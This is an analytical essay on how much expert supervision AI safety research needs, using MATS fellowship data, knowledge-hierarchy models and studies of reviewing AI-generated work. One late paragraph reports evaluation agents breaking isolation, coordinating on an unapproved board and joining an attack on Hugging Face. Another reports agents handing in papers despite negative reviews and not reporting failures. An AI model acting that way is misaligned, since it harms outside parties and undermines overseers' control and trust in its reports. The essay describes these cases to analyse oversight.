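| 0.1 | 50% | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 6 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
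| 0.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 25 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

If h is 0.05, a full-time adviser could serve 20 juniors even if every problem they met were an exception. If h is 0.7, she could serve fewer than five, even if they solved 70 per cent of their problems alone. So teams can be large in a field full of exceptions, provided that help is quick. At h = 0.05, a junior stuck on two days of work gets 48 minutes of the adviser's time. That may be enough to tell the junior which comparison to run, but probably not to find out why a definition fails.

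### What mentors give now

The best published figures come from fellowships, which pair newcomers with established researchers for a few months. One of the largest, MATS, takes about 300 fellows a year in Berkeley and London. Fellows in its main programme work full time on their research for 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, they should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Mentors in each research stream set their own hours, and the next table gives examples from that programme and from MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

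| Stream | Meetings each week | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 1 hour alone, 2 hours in a group | – |
| Alignment Research Center (theory of neural networks) | At least 1 hour, sometimes 2–3 | Fellows spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers |
| AI control | 1 hour | Replies to messages within two days |
| Scheming by AI systems | 1 hour | Replies within a day, extra calls on request |
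| Testing interpretability methods | 1 hour, in a group | Unscheduled check-ins |
| Pandemic modelling | 30–60 minutes | Weekly feedback from a postdoc or PhD student |

The mentor's total is larger than these figures, because she also reads drafts and answers messages. Two hours per fellow is probably a fair guess for a stream with a one-hour weekly meeting. Without messages, a fellow who gets stuck at a random moment would wait half a week, on average, for the next meeting, and a ten-week programme leaves time for few such waits.

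A group meeting takes the same amount of a mentor's time however many people come. In the agent foundations stream, a mentor with eight hours a week could see six fellows alone for an hour each and use the other two hours for the group. Each fellow would then get three hours of contact a week, though the group hours help her only if she learns from the discussion of other people's problems.

Group sizes are easier to find than hours. MATS has published how it filled its Winter 2024–25 programme.

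| Track | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7 | 18 | 2.6 |
| Oversight and control | 11 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 8 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Agency (including agent foundations) | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Governance | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |
| All | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |

The average mentor had two fellows, but the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, because more fellows were in large groups than in small ones. By summer 2026 there were 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Part of the fall comes from how mentors are counted, since several may now share a project. MATS (2026) reports more than 500 researchers and over 100 mentors since late 2021, and Neel Nanda alone has worked with about 60 fellows over several programmes.

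Other programmes have similar group sizes. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, puts three or four people on one paper under one supervisor. Anthropic's fellows programme began with a pilot that matched 10 to 15 people with Anthropic researchers for six months. The programme now runs several cohorts a year, and Anthropic says over 80 per cent of earlier fellows produced papers.

### Two readings of an hour a week

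Based on the estimates from the previous section, a junior should need about 2.4 hours of an expert's time a week for experiments on trained models, 6 for interpretability and 25 for conceptual work, not counting any checking. Mentors at MATS schedule between half an hour and three hours a week. The estimate for experiments is within that range, but the estimate for conceptual work is far above it.

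The estimates of h may be too high. A mentor who can see in ten minutes that a fellow's approach won't work may not need to solve the problem herself. If an interpretability fellow gets stuck on half of her two-day steps and her mentor gives her one hour a week, h is only 0.05, compared with the estimate of 0.3.

The other reading is that fellows get answers to only some of their questions. They save up problems for the weekly meeting, raise the two most urgent, and drop the rest or spend days on them. The hours would then reflect how much time mentors are willing to give, and would be weak evidence of how much help the work needs.

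On the first reading, mentors could take on many more fellows if they spent more of their week mentoring, while on the second they already have too many. The number of fellows per mentor in each track doesn't show which reading is right. Agency has fewer fellows per mentor than the other technical tracks, as the estimates suggest, but interpretability has the most, which the estimates don't suggest. MATS also sets these numbers itself, largely based on other researchers' ratings of each mentor.

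### Other reasons for small groups

Two fellows at two hours each take up a tenth of the mentor's week. The break-even condition derived earlier doesn't explain why she would stop there if helping is the better use of her time. Under that condition, whichever use is better at the start stays better, so she should spend either all of her week helping or none of it.

Doing her own research may keep her answers good. Take an interpretability researcher with p = 0.5, h = 0.3 and q = 0.4. If she divides her time equally between helping and her own work, she adds about 1.02 solved problems in the time a junior spends on one. If she helped full time and still knew as much, she would add 1.33. But if after a few years away from research she could answer only 20 per cent of the questions instead of 40, she would add 0.67, which is less than if she had kept spending half her time on research. Garicano's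 experts don't face this problem, because their knowledge never goes out of date.

Money also limits the size of groups. Anthropic's advertised stipend is $3,850 a week, and it budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing and other research expenses. Each fellow therefore costs roughly $32,000 a month, so a mentor who takes four fellows instead of two costs the programme more than $60,000 a month extra.

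Selection should work in the opposite direction, because if programmes picked the people who need the least help, p would be high and mentors could guide more of them. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 got offers. However, application information explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. Strict selection therefore doesn't ensure that fellows can manage alone.

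### Research managers as a middle layer

Many programmes also employ research managers, who follow several projects at once and help keep them moving. At MATS they meet most fellows and mentors every week. A former research manager describes the usual load in *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* as five groups, each with one mentor and three or four fellows, or 15 to 20 fellows in all. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a 2026 job notice, offers a part-time post with 8 to 14 fellows. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026) describes a layer above them, where one person leads three or four research managers and the team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows, or between 5 and 21 per research manager.

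In Garicano's model, the middle layer knows the solutions that are slightly too rare for juniors, but research managers mostly have a different kind of knowledge. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree and two to five years' experience in areas such as project management, mentoring or technical research. Deep familiarity with AI safety is desirable but not essential. Someone with this background can tell a fellow whether her plan fits into ten weeks, which draft to show whom, how to apply for a grant and which specialist to write to. Those with an engineering background can also help with code. Research managers are much less likely to know whether a surprising result is real or which of two hypotheses to spend the next month on.

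Fellows can usually tell a question about deadlines from one about results, so they can take each to the right person. This makes research managers more like specialists beside the mentor than a layer below her. It is harder when a fellow knows only that she is stuck. A research manager can then find out whether she needs a better plan, a software engineer or the mentor. In 2023, MATS gave a similar reason for having support staff. Mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss a project's technical side, and staff could help fellows decide how to use that time.

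A postdoc in the mentor's group fits the model better. He works on the same subject, knows more about it than the fellow and less than the mentor, and can pass questions he can't answer to the mentor. The pandemic modelling stream uses this arrangement, and its mentor schedules only 30 to 60 minutes a week.

Suppose that half an hour of the two hours a fellow needs each week goes to planning, writing and finding people. If a research manager takes this over, a mentor with eight hours can guide 8/1.5 = 5.3 fellows instead of 4. If a postdoc also handles half the research questions, the mentor can guide more than ten.

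Mentors seem to value the help, but at less than it costs. After the Winter 2023–24 programme, the median mentor told MATS that research management had let them get 10 per cent more done, and put its value at $3,000. Five such mentors would together value the work at $15,000, while a research manager in Berkeley costs $30,000 to $42,000 for twelve weeks at present salaries. For the manager to be worth the salary, most of the benefit would have to go to the fellows.

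### Staffing a team

Where p and q are both high, an organisation should hire juniors and put them under experts. For experiments on trained models, the estimated h(1 − p) is 0.06, so an expert can guide three juniors in eight hours a week, or eight juniors in half her week. If she also checks everything they solve, she can guide one or two juniors in eight hours, or about four in half her week. Teaching juniors to check one another's work would then help more than teaching them to ask fewer questions, because checking their work takes slightly more of her time than answering their questions.

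Where h is high, a weekly hour with each of four people achieves little, and it is better for an expert and a junior to work on one problem together. In the earlier example, the expert spent 144 minutes on a question, 90 of them hearing about the problem and finding out whether she could solve it. A partner who has worked on the same problem all week can skip most of that. But pairing leaves one fewer person to work on other problems, so it makes sense if neither could have solved the problem alone, if together they take less than half the time one of them would need alone, or if the junior learns enough to work alone later.

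Where q is low, most of an expert's answers don't help, so funders should support people who can work without them. If the field is short of ideas, *AI safety undervalues founders* similarly recommends prizes for new ideas, residencies and incubators for new research agendas. It also points out that most smart people are outside AI safety.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, would probably object to leaving newcomers on their own. Kidd has argued that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very capable, and that independent research is a worse option for them than a place in the programme. But much of what a programme provides takes no mentor time. Fellows share an office and meals with people who can read a draft or find a bug. A funder could give independent researchers a similar shared office and meals without promising them a mentor.

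MATS already does something like this after the first twelve weeks. About three in four fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS expects them to work with a lot of autonomy during that time. They still have mentors, but a fellow who needs an hour a month takes up about a quarter as much of a mentor's time as one who needs an hour a week.

It is hard to know who can work that way. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported their views in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. Some said that a three-month project is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates.

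### Are mentors the scarce input?

People who run these programmes disagree about what limits them. The interviews support the view that it is a shortage of mentors. Organisations told MATS that they had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise, and that a senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before quality suffers. They therefore hired people who needed hardly any supervision. In the model's terms, an organisation that can't increase T can grow only by hiring people with a high p. Anthropic's interpretability team also wrote in 2024 that its growth would probably depend on management capacity, according to a comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*.

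The case against a shortage of mentors comes mainly from MATS's own numbers. For Winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS planned for 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) lists funding, office space, housing and research management capacity as the resources that limit the programme, and does not include mentors. Kidd has also said that the field is short of research managers.

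Willing mentors may not be good ones, though. Twelve advisers scored the mentor applicants out of ten, and MATS generally accepted those with 7 or more and some with 5 to 7. Several accepted mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS looked for other mentors to fill the places but still ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80. So MATS had plenty of mentor applicants, but the mentors it most wanted had limited time.

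Some evidence suggests limits other than mentors and money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, even though many accept under 3 per cent of applicants. They may be unable to find or recognise enough people who meet their standards. Some large organisations told MATS that internal headcount limits kept them from hiring even when they clearly had the capacity.

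I think much of the disagreement goes away once we separate fellowships from jobs.

Short programmes need little mentor time. The review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026. If 2,500 fellows each met with a mentor for two hours a week over twelve weeks, they would need 60,000 hours of mentoring. A mentor who gives eight hours a week for 40 weeks a year provides 320 hours, so about 190 such mentors would be enough.

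A job requires far more supervision than a fellowship. About 80 per cent of MATS alumni work in AI safety, though according to the review the share is probably lower for other programmes. If 2,000 of the 2,500 fellows found jobs and each needed two hours of supervision a week for 48 weeks, they would need 192,000 hours a year, or 600 mentors. The next year's fellows would need another 600, unless the first group had by then become independent or begun to supervise others. So there can be more than enough people willing to mentor for a summer and still too few who can supervise a growing team.

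How soon juniors become supervisors then matters more than how many fellows each mentor takes. If juniors need five years to become supervisors, the shortage lasts much longer than if they need two.

### Measuring p, q, h and T

Fellowships could measure most of the model's quantities with little extra work. Fellows would record each step of their work, whether they finished it alone, whom they asked for help and whether the answer worked. Mentors and research managers would record the minutes they spent helping. If each step took two working days, 120 fellows would complete about 3,600 steps in twelve weeks, enough to estimate p for each strand of research. Estimating q would take longer, because a fellow may not learn for months whether advice about the direction of a project was good.

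Fellows should also write down the questions they didn't ask. If the log left these out, h(1 − p) would look small wherever mentors are short of time, and a programme might conclude that its mentors could take on more fellows.

Mentors' ratings are a poor measure of results. Mentors scored several qualities separately, but in the analysis of MATS's data, a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Spending more time with a fellow may also lead a mentor to rate her more highly. Reviewers who don't know who wrote a piece of work, or how much help the writer had, would give a fairer comparison. MATS already uses such reviews to decide who gets an extension.

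Comparing existing groups of different sizes won't show how much an extra fellow holds back the others, because MATS gives more fellows to mentors with higher ratings. A programme would have to vary mentors' time at random, for example by drawing lots to decide which fellows get two hours a week with their mentor and which get one. If those with two hours solve hardly any more problems, one hour is enough and mentors could take on more people. If they solve many more, the present groups are already too large for the time mentors give them.

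## What changes when the juniors are AI systems?

In every calculation so far, the juniors were people, who need a salary and time to train. AI systems now write code and run experiments too, and anyone with enough computing power can start another copy. The economists Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, worked out what happens when such systems join a knowledge hierarchy. (The final version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.)

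### AI as junior and AI as adviser

Ide and Talamàs start from the sorting model, in which people differ in the share of problems they can solve, and allow firms at most two layers. Then they add AI agents, which can attempt a problem without a person directing each step. The agents are copies of one system, so they can all solve the same share of problems. Computing power is so plentiful that people can't supervise all the agents, so some work alone. The owner of such an agent earns whatever it produces, and won't rent it out for less.

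An expert who supervises agents therefore pays for what they would have solved anyway and keeps the value of what she adds. If an agent can solve 60 per cent of all problems and she can solve 90 per cent, she can answer three-quarters of the questions it brings her. At h = 0.25, she has time for four questions while a junior works on one problem, so she adds three solved problems and keeps their value. The number she adds is q/h, the same as when an expert helps people.

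The next table gives people's earnings for h = 0.5 and evenly spread skill, which Ide and Talamàs also use in their illustrations. The agents can solve either 42.5 or 85 per cent of problems. In the last column, the agents can give advice but can't work on problems themselves.

| Share of problems a person can solve | No AI | Agents solve 42.5% | Agents solve 85% | Agents solve 85%, advice only |
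|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

Agents that solve 42.5 per cent of problems compete with juniors. The best experts switch to supervising agents, and a beginner who can solve nothing now gets help from someone who can solve 53 per cent of problems, rather than someone who can solve 76 per cent. Because the agents need supervisors, people who can solve between 53 and 76 per cent of problems become experts instead of juniors.

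Agents that solve 85 per cent of problems do both jobs. They advise the least skilled people, who earn more than before, and they replace the weakest experts, who become juniors. The most skilled person earns 2.00 with either kind of agent, because she has time for two questions and can answer both.

If agents can only advise, much of the computing power sits idle and advice is free. Everyone who can solve up to 73 per cent of problems takes it and earns 0.85. Experts earn less, because juniors with free advice are expensive to hire. Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is always lower than when agents can also work alone, so a rule against AI systems working alone would make pay more equal but reduce output.

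Like the basic model, this leaves out unnoticed failures and the need to check solutions.

### When a referral saves no time

The model also ranks everyone on one scale, so an expert can solve everything that an agent below her can. Current AI systems are better than people at some things and much worse at others. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) gives each problem two kinds of difficulty. People are better at one kind and AI systems at the other, and solving a problem requires enough knowledge of both. The person who takes over a problem now spends as long on it as on a new one, so h = 1. In Garicano's model, a hierarchy has no advantage when h = 1.

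Suppose that, of 100 problems, people and AI can both solve 20, only people can solve 30, only AI can solve 30, and neither can solve 20. Someone who picks problems at random solves half of them. If an AI system tries all 100 first, it leaves 50, of which she can solve 30, or 60 per cent. She solves more problems for the same number attempted, because the AI system has already solved some that she would have failed at. The hierarchy helps whenever a person succeeds more often on problems that AI has failed at than on problems in general.

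Better AI can then make her time either more or less valuable, even if it improves only where people are ahead. Suppose it learns to solve 5 of the 20 problems that neither people nor AI could solve, and 3 of the 30 that only people could. She now solves 27 of the remaining 42, or 64 per cent, up from 60 per cent. If it instead learns to solve 1 of the 20 and 9 of the 30, she solves 21 of the remaining 40, or 53 per cent.

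The result also depends on whether she can build on the AI system's unfinished work. Suppose the two together can solve 10 of the 20 problems that neither can solve alone, so that she now succeeds on 40 of the 50 problems that reach her. If the AI system then learns to solve 5 of those 10 by itself, as well as 3 that only she could solve, her success rate falls from 80 to 76 per cent, because she could have finished all eight of the problems it no longer passes to her. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who finds that AI tools tend either to solve a problem outright or to fail without leaving useful partial progress. If so, the calculation without joint work is closer to present conditions.

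It also means that a common measure of people's contribution, the gap between what the team solves and what AI solves alone, can mislead. In the first case of improvement, AI alone goes from 50 solved problems to 58 and the team goes from 80 to 85. The gap narrows from 30 to 27, even though each hour of the person's time produces more.

### Why teams may get smaller first

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that nobody needs to check an agent's work. In its model, AI systems sometimes produce wrong answers that look right, and only someone who knows the subject can tell. Firms can use AI to replace or assist either juniors or experts, which gives four arrangements. In all four, as AI improves, the number of juniors per expert first falls and then rises.

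When AI replaces juniors, it takes over the routine part of their work. Suppose a firm has 20 juniors whose questions keep two experts busy, a span of 10 juniors per expert, and it keeps 12 juniors after adopting AI. The experts still get nearly all the hard problems, so the span drops to 6. The remaining juniors mostly check the AI system's output, which takes more knowledge than the old work, so the firm hires better-trained people. Once they can handle half of the hard problems themselves, one expert is enough and the span rises to 12. In the other three arrangements, the firm first hires juniors who know less, because AI makes up for their lack of knowledge, and they bring the experts more questions.

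*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models how far a manager's span can rise. Each team member takes up a share c of the manager's time. AI can reduce the routine part of c, but not the part spent on important decisions between different ways to proceed, where nobody can easily try the alternatives first. If c is 0.2, of which 0.05 goes into such decisions, a manager can handle five people. Halving the routine part raises this to 8, and cutting it by 90 per cent raises it to about 15. Because the 0.05 remains, no improvement in AI can raise the span above 1/0.05 = 20.

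Farach, who works at Microsoft, says he assumes the floor and has not measured it. He also warns that the result for people who supervise people may not apply to people who supervise agents. He cites a benchmark in which AI models chose correctly 62 per cent of the time when the evidence they needed had already turned up, and 21 per cent when it would emerge only after much more work. Research involves many decisions of the second kind. But a group that can easily run both alternatives doesn't have to choose, so the floor may be low for quick experiments.

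The cap on the number of agents per expert also depends on how the work is organised. If ten agents work on one project, the expert chooses its direction once, but if they work on ten separate projects, the expert has to choose ten times. Only the work that each additional agent adds for the expert limits the number of agents.

A manager could in principle avoid the floor by letting some agents supervise others. In Ide and Talamàs's model no firm does this, because an agent in the upper layer would know only what the agents below it know. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a more practical obstacle, poor coordination between agents. In tests they cite, multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, often because agents misunderstood one another or lost information in handovers. Extra agents made performance on step-by-step planning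 39 to 70 per cent worse. In their model, firms shrink as AI gets better at individual tasks, because one human manager can do more with agents. Firms grow very large only if agents become good at working together.

### What happened to review at one software company

The best data on how much human attention AI-written work gets come from programming, where a colleague normally reviews each change before it goes into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

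| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| All proposed changes | 1 | 3.1 |
| People who review changes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

AI caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

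Each reviewer now had twice as many changes to review. The figures in the table imply that the number of reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds in total, but only by about a tenth per reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have a nearly fixed amount of time for careful review, and the company kept pace by approving more changes without it.

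Changes written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of the same size by the same author. This suggests that review takes longer, but the interval includes waiting as well as work, so it doesn't give the checking time k directly. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but note that it would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody understands. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI, with no limit on what engineers could spend on the tools.

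Open-source projects show a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors, so it may come from a few very active ones. For people the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Their changes were already getting less review than most in early 2024, before agents were in use.

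*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds to review AI-generated code than code written by people. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds. Either way, reviewing AI-written code seems to take somewhat longer than an ordinary review, but not several times longer. The main change is in the amount of code to review.

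### Research projects run by agents

A company can tell fairly soon whether code works. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that is harder to judge. They took the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded what the agent wrote.

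They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like those the authors took. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the money. A repeat of one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

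Two projects are too few to estimate a solve rate. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. But the result matches the earlier distinction between the steps of a project and the project as a whole. The agents' p was high for engineering steps, but they failed on the few decisions that determined whether the rest of the work was worth doing.

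Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several such cases. In one, Wen and colleagues (2026) had agents work in parallel on a standard problem in alignment research, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They report that the agents did better than people in a limited comparison. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. This is the company's own account, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card does not mention it.

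In the model, an automatic score makes k almost zero. A laboratory can then run a thousand agents and keep the best result. Without a score, a person has to read the results. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because grading each took an expert days.

Neither test measures q, the share of the agents' failures that an expert could have fixed. The authors knew good answers to both research questions, but only after months of work. In alignment research, an agent may fail at a question that no expert has answered.

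### Free juniors and scarce reviewers

When a human junior gives up on a problem, her employer has already paid for her time, so it makes sense for an expert to step in. An AI agent's time costs very little, so the expert can drop the problem, let the agent try another, and spend her own time checking solutions.

In the time a junior spends on one problem, the expert can approve 1/k correct solutions or solve q/h problems by answering questions. With the earlier estimates, these come to 10 and 3 for experiments on trained models, 5 and 1.3 for interpretability, and 2 and 0.14 for conceptual work, so checking yields more in all three. If she only checks, this reverses management by exception, because she spends her day on routine work and nobody deals with the exceptions.

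That suits an organisation with an endless supply of equally valuable problems. In research, the problems agents fail at may be the ones that matter, and a group that follows this rule will drift towards questions agents find easy, much as Wentworth says newcomers drift towards tractable ones. The expert should still answer a question if its solution is worth more than about three times a routine one in experimental work, or about 14 times in conceptual work.

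The calculation also assumes that agents report their failures. If an agent hands in every attempt as though it had succeeded, the expert must check them all and approves only p/k solutions. The next table assumes that agents solve the same share of problems as the human juniors in the earlier estimates, that the expert's checks are always right, and that she spends all her time checking.

| Solved problems, in the time a junior spends on one | Expert works alone | Expert checks agents that report failures | Expert checks agents that never do |
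|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on trained models | 0.88 | 10 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 0.70 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Conceptual and mathematical work | 0.19 | 2 | 0.2 |

Unreported failures reduce output by less than a third in experiments, because most attempts succeed anyway. In conceptual work they reduce it by nine-tenths, and the senior researcher would do about as well working alone. Adding agents doesn't help, because she already has more attempts than she can read.

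Some information about failure may never reach her. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. No review recommended acceptance, and many raised faults that the human graders later found. The agents added caveats and handed in the papers anyway. If a rule had required them to pass on the reviews, or to stop after ten bad ones, nobody would have needed to spend days on either paper.

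Agents may also take a problem to one another instead of to a person. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity evaluation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Imas and colleagues mention the evaluation as an example of what can go wrong when many agents interact without tight control.

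An AI reviewer between the agents and the expert can help even if it misses many errors. Suppose agents doing conceptual work hand in 100 attempts, 10 of them right, and a reviewer removes 60 per cent of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The expert now reads 46 attempts instead of 100 to find the same 10, so she approves more than twice as many solutions per hour. This is the same effect as in *The Turing Valley*, and it has the same limit. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent may overlook exactly the errors the agent makes.

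### Who trains the next experts

Checking agents' work takes people who know the subject, and until now most of them learned it by doing the work. Garicano and Rayo's model of apprenticeship, in which a trainee works in exchange for training, suggests why AI could threaten this way of learning. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), they extended the model in 2025 to ask when apprenticeships survive AI.

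In the simplified version used earlier, let a fully trained person's yearly output be 1, and suppose that AI systems can do a share *a* of it for almost nothing. An apprentice's labour is then worth only what he adds beyond *a*. Suppose also that supervising him costs the master 0.2 a year and that she discounts the future at 10 per cent. The table shows the apprenticeship that is best for her.

| Share of a trained person's output that AI can produce, a | Length of apprenticeship | Master's gain, in years of full output |
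|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 years | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 years | 0.15 |
| 0.8 or more | none | – |

At first, AI improves the terms for apprentices, who finish sooner. But the master's gain shrinks much faster than the length of the apprenticeship, and she stops taking apprentices once the value a trained person adds beyond AI no longer exceeds the cost of supervising him. The simple version of the model also assumes that she can teach as much as she likes on the first day. In practice, an apprentice may need years to learn to do more than an AI system can, and during that time his work can't pay for his training.

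AI can also raise the value of a trained person. In the earlier table of earnings, the most skilled person's pay rises from 1.58 to 2.00 once agents do the routine work. If AI raises the value of experts' work by more than it lowers the value of beginners' work, masters and apprentices both have more reason to accept years of training.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* objects that Garicano and Rayo look at one master and one apprentice, whereas technology also changes who learns from whom. Ide and Talamàs's model shows how large this effect could be. When AI agents can solve 42.5 per cent of problems, a junior who can solve 40 per cent works with an expert who can solve 69 per cent instead of one who can solve 92. If juniors learn mainly from the people who answer their questions, the next generation of experts will know less, even if firms keep hiring.

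Other replies concern the transition. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) argue that people who can delegate to agents make less effort to learn, which erodes the knowledge everyone draws on. Friebel and colleagues (2026) find that firms may stop hiring juniors and later resume. If juniors take five years to become experts, a firm that stopped hiring them for three years would notice the shortage of experts only five years after the freeze began.

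Hiring has already changed. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that early-career employment had fallen by about 13 per cent in the American occupations most exposed to AI. In the Brynjolfsson team's August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in such jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Another study cited by Xu and colleagues found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 per cent within six quarters, mostly by hiring fewer people. Neither study measured what the remaining juniors learned.

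Reports from particular professions are mixed. Ide and Talamàs cite researchers who found that junior analysts in investment banks had less contact with senior partners after AI took over shared tasks. They also cite a survey of merger lawyers, which found that AI had freed juniors from document review to do legal analysis and work with clients. At the software company, the fall in written comments may have deprived juniors of some training, because developers also learn from reviewers' feedback.

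Alignment research differs from these trades in that fellowships pay trainees from grants, so a fellow's labour doesn't have to cover the cost of teaching her. She can still lose the practice and the feedback. One way to keep both is to let juniors check agents' work first and pass on only the cases they can't judge. If juniors can settle 70 per cent of the cases, and each remaining case takes the expert as long as before, the expert can handle 33 solutions at k = 0.1 instead of 10. The juniors also see many attempts, good and bad, and hear from the expert about the ones that puzzled them. They will miss some errors, so the expert would need to recheck a sample of what they approve.
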